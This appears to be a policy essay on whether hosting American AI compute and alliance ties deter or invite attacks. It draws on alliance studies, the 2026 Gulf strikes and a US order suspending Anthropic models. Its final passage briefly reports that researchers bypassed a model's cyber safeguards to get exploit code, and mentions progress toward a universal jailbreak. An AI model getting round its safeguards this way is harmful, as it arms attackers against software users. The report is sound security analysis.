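Only promises to help a partner if it was attacked were associated with fewer disputes, and the difference was modest. The chance of a dispute was 0.52 per cent with such a promise and 0.63 per cent without one. The difference was larger when a major power made this promise to a minor power, whose chance of facing a violent dispute was 39 per cent lower, at 0.31 per cent instead of 0.51. Promises that allowed a partner to strike first were associated with more disputes. Benson suggests that states may sign such pacts as a last resort when war is already close, or that the enemy may attack early because it expects an attack.

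Benson's result for promises that leave room to stay out matters most for American partners. His example is the 1954 US treaty with Taiwan, under which each side would act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so Congress could refuse. He notes that this clause is common in American alliances. Such promises had no clear effect on violent attacks, but they were associated with about a third lower odds of non-violent disputes, such as threats and shows of force, against minor powers. If that is right, a typical American treaty discourages threats and shows of force more than it discourages attacks.

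Benson's results are less solid than the percentages suggest. The 18 per cent reduction depended on controlling for whether the two states were neighbours and how similar their foreign policies were. When he applied Leeds's categories to the whole period up to 2000, the effect of defensive pacts disappeared, although Johnson and Leeds, using different control variables, found a 20 per cent reduction over almost the same years. Leeds's result for offensive pacts was also fragile. It lost statistical significance when Benson removed 215 of the 69,730 rows, and more than a third of the removed rows came from 1939 to 1944.

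### Why the comparison can mislead

States do not sign defence pacts at random, which can distort comparisons between members and non-members. In an invented example, 20 of 100 states live in dangerous regions and face a 10 per cent chance of attack each year, while the other 80 face a 1 per cent chance. Signing a pact halves a state's risk. Fifteen of the endangered states sign, but only five of the safer ones do. On average, members are then attacked in 3.9 per cent of years and non-members in 1.6 per cent. A researcher comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that pacts more than double the risk of attack.

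The distortion can also make a useless pact look protective. Suppose a pact has no effect on attacks, and a cautious great power offers it to eighteen safe states and only two endangered ones. Members suffer attacks in 1.9 per cent of years and non-members in 3 per cent. The pact seems to cut the risk by more than a third because the great power avoided partners it might have had to defend.

Researchers can control for measurable dangers, such as a neighbour's army or the number of past disputes, but they can't measure the neighbour's intentions. Georgia wanted to join NATO partly because it feared Russia, and no dataset has a reliable measure of that fear. Benson accepts that this problem may confound his results, and Kenwick and colleagues accept the same about theirs.

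*Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (Campbell, 2019) is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of defence pacts from hidden factors that affect both pacts and disputes. Campbell reused Johnson and Leeds's data for 1816 to 2000 and estimated two equations together, one for whether a state has a defence pact and one for whether it faces a dispute. The method needs a variable that influences pacts but has no other influence on attacks. He chose infant mortality, reasoning that governments under pressure to spend on public health save money by relying on allies for defence. The estimated effect of a pact was −0.016, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.053 to 0.016, so the data are compatible with no effect.

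Campbell concludes that pacts neither deter nor provoke, and that the true reduction is 1.6 per cent rather than 20 per cent. That comparison is doubtful because his figure is a difference between two probabilities, while Johnson and Leeds's 20 per cent is a proportional reduction in a small probability. If his −0.016 meant 1.6 percentage points, it would be more than twice the entire yearly risk in Benson's data. The direction of the change is also odd. His best-fitting model implies that hidden factors make both pacts and disputes more likely, as in the invented example where endangered states sign. Correcting for this should make pacts look more protective, but in his results they look less so. He also changed the control variables, which may explain part of the drop in the estimated effect.

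Infant mortality is a questionable choice as well, because poor and badly governed states have high infant mortality and may also be easier to attack. Campbell controls for income and civil war, which helps but may not be enough. His model predicts disputes better than the older one, though he says neither predicts them well. Eighteen of the nineteen versions he ran showed either no effect or a provoking one. This is a good reason to distrust the 20 per cent figure, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

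### American troops in and near partner states

Garrisons are a closer parallel to hosted data centres than treaties are. The most detailed research on them comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military. Its study *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, by O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues, compared where and in what numbers American troops had been stationed since the Second World War with the conflicts that followed. On average, states with American troops nearby faced a lower chance of interstate war, and American allies with troops nearby started fewer disputes. But threats and displays of force were more common in those places. Where many American troops were inside a country, potential US adversaries also started more serious disputes, though still short of war.

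Hosting US troops seems to bring a country fewer wars but more confrontations, though the troops may be only part of the cause. RAND found that the United States started more disputes where it had more troops, and its team suggests that Washington may have put the troops there because it expected a fight. South Korea has hosted tens of thousands of Americans for over seventy years and has faced North Korean threats for most of that time, but the two Koreas would be hostile without the troops. The Cato Institute's *Do US Bases Overseas Create Peace*, which is critical of foreign bases, objects that the RAND model can't establish causation or separate the troops from other reasons why wars have become rarer. That objection applies equally to the finding Cato likes, that more troops go with more disputes.

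Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, compared types of troops using disputes from 1946 to 2010. They first modelled where the United States sends forces, which corrects for selection as far as measurable factors explain it. They found less evidence of deterrence for more mobile forces. According to RAND's summary of the study, the clearest effect came from heavy ground forces (units with tanks and artillery), especially when they were near a potential adversary but not right on its border. Light infantry inside the defended state was associated with more disputes, both minor and serious, but not with more wars (Vandiver 2020, *Armor units outperform airborne, Air Force and Navy in deterring aggression overseas*). The study found little or no evidence that air and naval forces deter. Frederick and colleagues think a force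 that can leave quickly may look like a weaker commitment.

Gartzke and Kagotani disagree with the RAND teams about troops inside an ally's borders. For each American ally and year since 1950, they compared the share of the ally's rivals that started a dispute with it to how fast US spending on military personnel in that country was growing relative to spending overall. As that relative growth went from its lowest to its highest values, the predicted share fell from 25 to 9 per cent. For growth in troops near the ally but not on its soil, the share rose from 13 to 65 per cent.

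Those ranges are wide. A rise of 100 percentage points in relative growth on an ally's own soil, roughly a doubling of spending there within a year, lowered the odds of a dispute by only about 9 per cent. The results also differ from RAND's partly because the two measure different things. A country with a large garrison that never changes counts as heavily garrisoned in the RAND data but scores close to zero for Gartzke and Kagotani, who measure whether Washington is raising or lowering an ally's priority. Like RAND, Gartzke and Kagotani find that troops stationed nearby go with more disputes short of war. They also checked whether the causation ran the other way, with disputes leading Washington to send more troops, and found no sign of it.

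### Ties without troops or a promise

The pact studies give little support to the idea that joining a compute bloc deters attacks. In Benson's data, explicit promises to defend a partner if an enemy attacked it were associated with fewer attacks, while promises that left room to stay out had no clear effect on violence. The Pax Silica texts contain neither kind of defence promise.

A compute tie could still strengthen a member's existing defence treaty with Washington. Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu found that pacts deter better when the allies are powerful, have similar foreign policies and coordinate their armed forces in peacetime, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). A partner that adopts American export controls and drops Chinese equipment brings its foreign policy closer to Washington's.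 This might make the American promise to defend South Korea a little more believable, but the Emirates have no such treaty to strengthen.

Military aid is probably the nearest parallel to a compute tie without troops, since the United States gives a partner something valuable without having to promise to fight. O'Mahony and colleagues found no consistent link between American military aid and conflict between states, but aid was associated with more repression and more anti-government activity within recipient countries. Aid could have opposing effects on interstate conflict that cancel out, or a real benefit that selection obscures because threatened states ask for more weapons. But weapons at least help a host defend itself, which a data centre doesn't, so any benefit from servers alone should be even harder to find.

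The RAND results suggest that a force deters when it is both hard to withdraw and able to destroy an invading army, as heavy ground units are. Aircraft and warships can do enormous damage but leave easily, and the evidence that they deter is thin. A data centre takes years to build and can't be moved, so hosting one may signal a stronger commitment than offering remote access to a model, but it can't fight an invader. The closer comparison is light infantry stationed in the host country, which is present but too weak to stop an invasion, and which was associated with more disputes. By that comparison, a host with servers and no heavy forces might face more confrontations without being protected from war. This is a guess from an analogy, and the correlation behind it may exist because light troops are sent to dangerous places.

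If Morrow's result extends beyond formal pacts, it would have different implications for different members of the bloc. The Emirates and Iran have quarrelled over three islands since 1971, so an American tie is less likely to create new hostility between them. Argentina and the Netherlands have no comparable history of conflict with China, so a tie that Beijing reads as military could be a provocation. The studies here count disputes that someone starts with a partner. Wars into which an ally pulls its protector need to be counted separately, as Beckley does in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*.

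Better data on the bloc itself will take a long time to collect. Suppose that each of 25 members has ten plausible attackers, and that each attacker has Benson's 0.63 per cent yearly chance of starting a dispute. The members would face about 1.6 disputes a year. If membership cut the risk by 18 per cent, as the most effective type of promise in Benson's study did, it would take close to eighty years of records to distinguish the reduction from chance, even with a perfect comparison group. A doubling of the risk would be detectable within about three years. Both figures assume that disputes happen independently, but a single war can produce several at once, as Iran's strikes on the Emirates and Bahrain did in March 2026.

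## How partners are drawn into each other's conflicts

A host's quarrel with a neighbour can draw in its supplier, and a war the supplier chooses can lead to missile attacks on the host. American scholars have written mostly about the first danger, but the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf experienced the second in 2026.

### Entrapment, entanglement and chain gangs

Many scholars use entrapment and entanglement interchangeably. Tongfi Kim distinguished them in 2011, and Beckley adopted the distinction, as Jennifer Lind notes in *Article Review 52* (2016), a critique of Beckley's work. Entanglement means entering any war because of an alliance. It counts as entrapment only if the ally caused the war by behaving aggressively. It would be entrapment if the United Arab Emirates, confident of American help, landed troops on an island it disputes with Iran, and the United States felt obliged to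 fight the war that followed. If Iran attacked the Emirates unprovoked, and the United States joined mainly so that Japan and South Korea would not doubt its commitments, that would be entanglement without entrapment.

A treaty that promises help only against an unprovoked attack gives the protector a way out if its ally starts the fight. But if the ally is attacked without provocation, the protector may still end up in a war it would rather have avoided. Treaties can also limit the territory they cover. When Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Russia stayed out, arguing that its alliance with Armenia covered only Armenia itself.

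Compute agreements have no such limits, because they contain no promise to fight. That makes it legally easy for Washington to stay out of a partner's war, but it also means nobody has agreed where American support stops. Britain had no treaty obliging it to defend the Ottoman Empire when the Ottomans went to war with Russia in 1853. But it moved warships to the Turkish straits, then into the Black Sea, and by March 1854 it was at war with Russia itself. Sending air defences to guard an American data centre in a partner state could be a similar first step.

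Even without a promise to fight, allies can drag each other into wars if the defeat of one would put the other in mortal danger. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this chain-ganging, because when one chained prisoner goes over a cliff, the others follow. The usual example is 1914, when Germany could not restrain Austria-Hungary by threatening to stay out, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Christensen and Snyder expect chain-ganging where several powers of similar strength depend on one another and leaders think attacking is easier than defending, since an ally might then fall before help arrives. In the 1930s leaders thought defending was easier, and Britain and France each hoped that someone else would stop Hitler.

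Following the theorist Kenneth Waltz, Christensen and Snyder add that two superpowers should be able to avoid chain-ganging, since neither depends on its small allies for its own survival. That reasoning applies to most members of a compute bloc. The United States could probably survive losing every data centre now running in the Gulf. Taiwan is the most likely exception, because the United States depends on its chip plants and a war could shut them down within days.

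### How often American alliances have led to unwanted wars

Beckley searched all 188 militarized disputes the United States took part in between 1948 and 2010 for evidence that an alliance had led American leaders away from a strict pursuit of the national interest. He found some evidence in 18 disputes, which belonged to five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. After examining the five closely, he thought even these were far from clear-cut, because American leaders had other reasons to get involved, they limited what they did for the ally, or allies held them back.

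He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States went back on a commitment or stopped an ally from attacking someone. He blames most American overreach on "self-entrapment", the habit of defining the national interest too broadly and underestimating what a war will cost.

Lind thinks Beckley defines entanglement too narrowly. She counts any war that leaders fight out of concern for their alliances, whether or not the allies asked for it. During the Vietnam War, American officials argued that they had to fight to keep the trust of Japan and NATO, but Beckley dismisses this as a mistake because the NATO allies wanted the United States to stay out. Lind also objects that he scrutinized only the 18 suspicious disputes, not the other 170. In the Korean War, which he counts as free of entanglement, American officials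 worried openly about their standing in Western Europe and Japan. She suspects the same of the Berlin and Cuban missile crises.

Lind is right about the definition, and a count of disputes is a poor measure anyway. It gives a naval incident the same weight as Vietnam, which killed about 58,000 Americans, more than all the country's other wars from 1948 to 2010 combined. But one of her objections helps Beckley's case. A list of disputes that the United States joined leaves out every ally's war that it avoided, so it may understate how often Washington stayed out.

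According to RAND's review *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no case in which an ally, emboldened by an American commitment, behaved aggressively and pulled the United States into war. But they have found cases where Washington fought partly to protect its reputation or because it had adopted an ally's interests as its own. In a compute bloc, the main concern is reputation. A host probably can't trick Washington into a war, but the more governments rely on the American AI stack, the more of them will watch how Washington treats one that is attacked.

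### Holding a partner back or emboldening it

An alliance can encourage a partner to take more risks because its ally would bear some of the consequences, an effect economists call moral hazard. It can also give the stronger ally a means of control. Victor Cha argues that the United States designed its Asian alliances in the 1950s partly to restrain the leaders it was protecting. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan both wanted to reunify their countries by force. Their treaties made them depend on the United States, which gave it a say in whether they tried.

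In *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014), Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds model a crisis among a challenger, its target and the target's ally. The ally can threaten to stay out unless the target accepts a reasonable demand. If the target values the alliance, it may concede where it would otherwise have fought. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, show that emboldening a target can also keep the peace, because a challenger that expects the target to fight may never make a demand.

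A supplier can restrain a host only if its threat to stay out of the host's conflicts is believable. A supplier that sells the host remote access to a model can make that threat because it would lose little by staying out. The threat is less believable when the supplier's own companies have billions of dollars of machinery in the host, and least believable in Taiwan.

This risk has arisen with Taiwan before. After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek kept Taiwan and a few small islands close to the mainland, including Kinmen and Matsu. Communist artillery began shelling Kinmen in September 1954, and that December the United States signed a defence treaty with Chiang's government. The treaty covered only Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, unless both sides later agreed to add other territory. In an exchange of notes, Chiang's government also accepted that it would use force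 only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence. The United States was therefore committed to defending Taiwan but could veto an invasion of the mainland.

The veto held, and Chiang never launched his invasion. In early 1955 the Americans also persuaded him to give up the Dachen islands, further north, but he refused when they asked him to leave Kinmen and Matsu. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) reports that Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed Washington to make him withdraw, because they feared a war over the islands would involve them.

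Chiang instead stationed about a third of his army on the islands. By August 1958, when Communist artillery began a far heavier bombardment, losing the islands would have meant losing those troops, and with them much of Taiwan's defence. Although the treaty did not name the islands, American warships escorted his supply convoys to within a few miles of Kinmen, and American planners considered nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields. In October, Washington got Chiang to declare that he would not rely mainly on force to return to the mainland.

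The treaty therefore restrained Chiang from starting the largest war he wanted, but he widened the American commitment by putting something valuable in an exposed place. A host could try the same with a data centre by encouraging an American company to build one near a disputed border. Conditions against aggression would not prevent this, because the host would not need to do anything aggressive.

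### The risk across 25 hosts

A small risk from each partner adds up across a large bloc. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier has 25 hosts, each with a 2 per cent chance of going to war in a given year, and that the supplier joins one in ten of those wars. Each host then gives the supplier a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of entering a war. If the wars are independent, the chance that the supplier enters at least one is 1 − 0.998²⁵, or 4.9 per cent a year.

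If data centres and chip deals make the supplier more committed, so that it joins 30 per cent of its hosts' wars, each host has a 0.6 per cent chance a year of drawing it into a war. With 25 hosts, the supplier's yearly chance of entering at least one war rises to 1 − 0.994²⁵, or 14.0 per cent. Over ten years, the chance rises from 39 to 78 per cent.

The chance that the supplier will respond also deters attackers, so the same ties should make the hosts' wars rarer. To cancel the increase in the supplier's risk, deterrence would have to cut each host's risk by two thirds, from 2 per cent a year to 0.67 per cent. In Benson's data, the most effective kind of promise was associated with 18 per cent fewer disputes, and with 39 per cent fewer violent ones when a major power protected a minor one. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover disputes rather than wars. But if deterrence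 cut the hosts' wars by 18 per cent, the supplier could raise its rate of joining only from 10 to about 12 per cent without adding to its own risk.

Emboldening or restraining hosts changes the supplier's risk of war by changing how often they fight. If the ties encouraged hosts to take risks and raised their yearly chance of war to 3 per cent, the supplier's chance of entering a war would reach 20 per cent. If the supplier used its influence to halve the hosts' wars, its chance would still be 7.2 per cent, higher than it was at the start. However, the calculation treats every war as separate, and a single war can involve several hosts.

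The calculation is different for a host. Suppose its yearly risk of being attacked is 2 per cent without the tie. Suppose also that the supplier starts a war in the host's region in 4 per cent of years, and that in half of those wars the supplier's enemy attacks the host because of the tie. This adds 2 percentage points to the host's yearly risk. Even if the tie deterred every other enemy, the host's risk would still be 2 per cent.

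### What Gulf governments knew before the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired on its Arab neighbours less than three hours later. *The U.S./Israel War against Iran and its Implications on GCC Security*, a Qatar University study by Cengiz, Battaloglu and Al Qawasmi, notes that Gulf governments had spent the previous weeks declaring that they would not let anyone use their territory or airspace to attack another country. Iran said it was hitting only American bases that had launched or helped the attack. Gause's *American Bases in the Gulf* (2026) reports that every Gulf government refused to let American forces launch attacks from its soil, though they allowed other uses, such as refuelling.

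Officials from two Gulf countries told the Associated Press that Washington had given them no advance notice of the attack and had ignored their warnings. Saudi Arabia may have been less reluctant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had phoned Trump several times in the preceding month to urge an attack. A Saudi spokesman called such reports false, according to Arab News' *Saudi spokesperson refutes Washington Post report on lobbying Trump* (2026). The AP and Post accounts could both be true, since a government can argue for a war without being told when it will start.

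If the Post's report is right, one host urged its supplier to fight, and other hosts were attacked as a result. Attitudes also changed after the first strikes. Governments that never chose a war can still want to finish it once the enemy has attacked them. AP's *Gulf allies privately make case to keep fighting* (2026) reports that by the end of March, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were leading Gulf efforts to persuade Trump to keep fighting until Iran was much weaker.

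### Which Gulf states Iran hit hardest

Joseph Farsakh of CSIS argues that Iranian fire followed political alignment. The Emirates had recognised Israel in the Abraham Accords of 2020 and worked closely with its security services, and Iran hit them hardest. He writes that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait had hedged more and suffered less. Two sets of figures can be used to check this argument. *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States* (Jalal, 2026) counts the missiles and drones that Iran and its allied militias fired up to 7 April, and treats the totals as minimums. *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (ACLED, 2026) counts attacks on non-military infrastructure, such as refineries, airports and data centres. In the table, the missile and drone figures come from Jalal, the infrastructure figures from ACLED, and the description of American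 forces from Gause.

| State | American forces | Formal ties with Israel | Missiles to 7 April | Drones to 7 April | Infrastructure attacks, 28 Feb–8 April | Infrastructure attacks, 18 June–30 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | Access to local facilities | Yes | 546 | 2,221 | 47 | 0 |
| Kuwait | Formal bases | No | 365 | 803 | 32 | 10 |
| Saudi Arabia | Access to local facilities | No | 85 | 846 | 26 | 1 |
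| Bahrain | Formal bases | Yes | 188 | 477 | 27 | 7 |
| Qatar | Formal bases | No | 205 | 111 | 11 | 0 |
| Oman | Access to local facilities | No | None recorded | 20 | 7 | 0 |

Kuwait is the main problem for Farsakh's argument. It has no relations with Israel, yet it took more fire than anyone except the Emirates. The two were nearly level per million residents, at roughly 230 and 250 missiles and drones. Bahrain, which like the Emirates signed the Abraham Accords, took about 400 per million. That fits his argument better, but Bahrain also hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet.

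American bases explain where the missiles went better than where the drones went. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, the three states with formal bases, received 55 per cent of the missiles fired at the Gulf but only 31 per cent of the drones. Half of the drones went to the Emirates. Early figures also fit this pattern, with Reuters (2026) reporting that by 3 March Qatar had already detected 101 ballistic missiles, about half of the total it would face by 7 April. Qatar had mediated between Washington and Tehran for years, but it also has the largest American air base in the Middle East. Jalal thinks the base explains Qatar's unusually high share of missiles, though he had no data on what the missiles were aimed at.

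Distance matters too, but it can't explain everything. Analysts in Alhurra's *Iran's Gulf Strikes* say Iran can more easily use drones and short-range missiles against nearby states, and that good air defences discourage attacks. The security analyst HA Hellyer told Al-Monitor (2026) that the Emirates are an easier drone target than Israel, and that hitting their diversified economy has wider repercussions. Kuwait also borders Iraq, where some of the militias that fired on the Gulf are based. But Oman, just across the Strait of Hormuz from Iran, recorded only about twenty drones. Oman was a mediator and had stayed on good terms with Tehran.

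The later part of the war is more informative than the totals, because each state's location and bases stayed the same while its policy changed. In early May, Iran's attacks still singled out the Emirates, according to Semafor. Iranian officials denied one strike on an Emirati port but said the Emirates must not be a "nest" for Americans and Israelis. The Emirates then restored flights and trade with Iran. Between 18 June and 30 July, after a memorandum between Washington and Tehran had broken down and fighting had resumed, ACLED recorded no attacks on Emirati infrastructure. Kuwait and Bahrain stayed hostile to Iran, struck it in early July, and suffered 17 of the 18 attacks in that period.

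The Emirates kept their American and Israeli ties throughout, so alignment with Washington alone did not cause the attacks. Iran seems to have responded more to how each state behaved towards it. But seventeen attacks are a small sample, and the causation may partly run the other way, since Kuwait and Bahrain may have struck Iran because it was hitting them. AI projects explain even less of the pattern, as Saudi Arabia had far larger AI plans than Kuwait but was attacked less.

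Gause thinks Iran would have struck the Gulf monarchies even if they had helped the United States without hosting its bases, because it wanted to hurt the world economy until Washington stopped. He also points out that American protection had mostly worked. Between the Gulf War of 1990–91 and Israel's bombing of Qatar in September 2025, he counts only one attack by another state on a Gulf monarchy, the Iranian strike on Saudi oil plants in 2019. Even in June 2025, when the United States joined Israel's war on Iran, Iran limited itself to a largely symbolic strike on the American base in Qatar. In his view, deterrence failed in 2026 because Washington stopped defending the existing order and tried to overthrow the Iranian government, which then had little reason to hold back.

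If Gause is right, a tie can protect a host for decades and then expose it, depending on what the supplier does. To judge the tie's value, a host therefore has to consider its own behaviour and its enemies' intentions, and predict who will govern in Washington.

### How Gulf governments changed course

According to Nakhoul's *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (2026), more than three months of war had deeply shaken Gulf confidence in American protection by June. The six Gulf governments responded differently. Qatar expelled Iran's military and security attachés in March but kept working for a diplomatic settlement. The Emirates reopened trade with Iran while drawing closer to the United States and Israel. In RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties*, the Emirati presidential adviser Anwar Gargash says, "Our main security partner is the United States," and expects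 Israeli influence in the Gulf to grow.

In late July Saudi Arabia joined the United States in striking pro-Iranian militias in Iraq, but days later its defence minister flew to Washington to say that the kingdom favoured de-escalation, according to Axios' *Saudi defense minister holds urgent meeting with Trump after Iraq strikes* (2026). Trump had just threatened Iran's energy network, and Iran had responded by warning Gulf governments that it would hit theirs, according to five sources cited in Hafezi and Nakhoul's *Exclusive-Iran threatens to hit Gulf states if US launches new strikes* (2026).

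On 1 August Trump spoke to the Saudi crown prince and then dropped a plan for what he called "the biggest attack since World War II". By his account in Fortune (2026), Gulf leaders had told him they "would much prefer a deal as opposed to an attack". Unnamed Iranian officials had also asked him to hold off, so the Gulf appeal may not have been decisive. Even so, this is the clearest case in this war of hosts restraining their supplier, Washington. Iran's threat against the hosts probably contributed by giving them a reason to plead with Washington.

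Peh and colleagues studied South Korea during three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. They describe how a weaker ally that fears both abandonment and its protector's next war tries to manage the conflict. It argues for restraint in private, looks for outside support, and makes offers to the adversary, while taking care to look loyal. The Gulf states did most of this in the summer of 2026. They still feared both more war and less American protection in September, when they met Trump in New York as he weighed whether to "annihilate" Iran's regime (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026, *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears*).

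Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington without breaking with it, and doubts that they will move their technology investments elsewhere. The record so far fits this, since none of the six gave up its American ties and most tried to gain more influence over what Washington does.

### Consultation as a remedy

Early in the Cold War, American bombers that could carry atomic weapons used British airfields, and Britain asked for a say in how the United States used those bases. A Soviet attack on the airfields would have destroyed much of Britain, in a war that the United States might have started. In January 1952 President Truman and Prime Minister Churchill confirmed in a joint statement that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments, in light of the circumstances at the time.

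Peh and colleagues write that in the late 1950s, Japanese leaders also feared that American bases would involve them in a war with the Soviet Union or China, and their security treaty gave them no way to influence American conduct. When the two countries replaced the treaty in 1960, the United States promised to consult Japan before using its bases there for combat operations elsewhere.

The British understanding has had mixed results. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including those in Britain, without first asking for Britain's agreement. In April 1986 it asked, and Margaret Thatcher let American bombers fly from British bases to attack Libya. Within days, kidnappers in Lebanon killed two British hostages and an American, apparently in revenge. Consultation gave Britain a choice in 1986, but it made Britain share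 responsibility for the raid.

A veto over the use of their bases would not have protected the Gulf states in 2026, because Iran fired on them even though they had refused to let the Americans launch attacks from their soil. A veto helps only if the enemy believes the host has used it and cares. A say in whether the United States goes to war at all would protect a host better, but no American president is likely to grant one, partly because a surprise attack depends on few people knowing about it. After the June deal with Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Gulf ministers that Washington would make no decisions that undermine its regional allies, according to The National's *US ‘will be in constant contact with Gulf states’ during talks* (2026). That assurance is weaker than Britain's because it lets Washington judge what undermines an ally.

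Early warning is a more realistic request. The officials who spoke to AP complained that they had no time to prepare for the missiles and drones. Even a day's notice would let a government put its air defences on alert, clear its airspace and move people away from likely targets.

A host country's ban on military use would be harder to apply to data centres than to airfields, because the host can see bombers take off but can't see what a server is computing. Farsakh writes that Amazon's cloud in the Gulf, which ran local banking and civil services, was also processing targeting data for American operations, and that nobody had meaningfully consulted Gulf governments. If a host did forbid military work on its soil, the operator could move that work to another country within hours, and an enemy couldn't check that the work had moved.

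## What hosts do when a supplier can cut off access

An operator that can move military work out of a host state within hours can stop serving that host just as fast. Treaty allies usually abandon each other by staying out of each other's wars. In a compute bloc, a supplier state can also abandon a host in peacetime, by telling a company in a letter to stop service. Losing the service is unlikely to cause a war by itself, so most of the danger comes from what governments do because they fear losing it.

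### How control of a hub becomes leverage

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how ordinary commerce gives a government this kind of power. Networks for money and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by connecting where others already are. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the companies that run it and officials who know how to use that authority. It can then collect information on everyone who uses the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut chosen users out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

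SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries the messages banks use to pay one another across borders. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In March 2012, with the US Congress threatening the company with sanctions, the EU ordered it to disconnect some thirty Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports roughly halved, partly because of the disconnection and partly because of an EU embargo on Iranian oil.

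American AI companies are hubs of the same sort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to catch misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). American authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American company stores anywhere in the world. A foreign ministry that relies on such a model has to consider that Washington might read its questions as well as cut off its access.

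A supplier's leverage weakens when it is used, because the state under pressure looks for alternatives. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) gives the example of Japan, which in 2019 restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories need. The controls put pressure on South Korea, but also led it to find suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan.

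### How fast a supplier can cut each tie

A supplier can cut off or restore remote access to a model faster than any other tie, because every request passes through machines that the supplier's company controls.

Losing a cloud service can do more damage, because the customer's data and software sit on the operator's machines. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. India's government had no part in the EU's decision. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service in just over a week. That September Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after press reports that the unit used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The unit had some weeks of warning, which Nayara did not, and had reportedly already moved its data elsewhere.

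Chips that a host already owns keep working after a cutoff. Chinese companies went on running the Nvidia chips they had bought before the American ban of October 2022, and repair shops in China kept them going. But the host gradually falls behind. Suppose its chips last five years and are spread evenly by age, so that a fifth of them retire each year, while the supplier doubles its own compute annually. A year after the last delivery, the host has 80 per cent of its old compute, but its compute relative to the supplier's has fallen to 40 per cent of what it was. After two years, it has fallen to 15 per cent. The supplier cannot quickly reverse this, since a host that has missed two years of deliveries needs new chips and somewhere to put them.

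A supplier can usefully threaten to cut off a model in a crisis that lasts days, or to withhold chips in a rivalry that lasts years. Cloud services lie in between, and losing them suddenly would probably do the most harm to a government that had not prepared.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

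At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order made no exception for citizens of NATO allies. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

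Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

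The order's legal basis was weak in places. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to nearly everyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, questions whether sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply counts as exporting the model, since the user never sees its weights or code. Commerce could answer that rivals can train their own models on a large number of replies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found Commerce's authority plausible but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export controls, because existing rules had not traditionally covered it. One company sued on 23 June, and Commerce dropped the order a week later.

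Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, apparently prompted the letter. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and the company had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor, and its later tests found that eight other models, some much weaker, could write the same exploit. Britain's AI Security Institute had separately reported progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks many of a model's blocked abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to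 disable new frontier models* (2026). So the government had some reason to worry about Fable 5's safeguards, even if the Amazon report was weak grounds for a worldwide ban.

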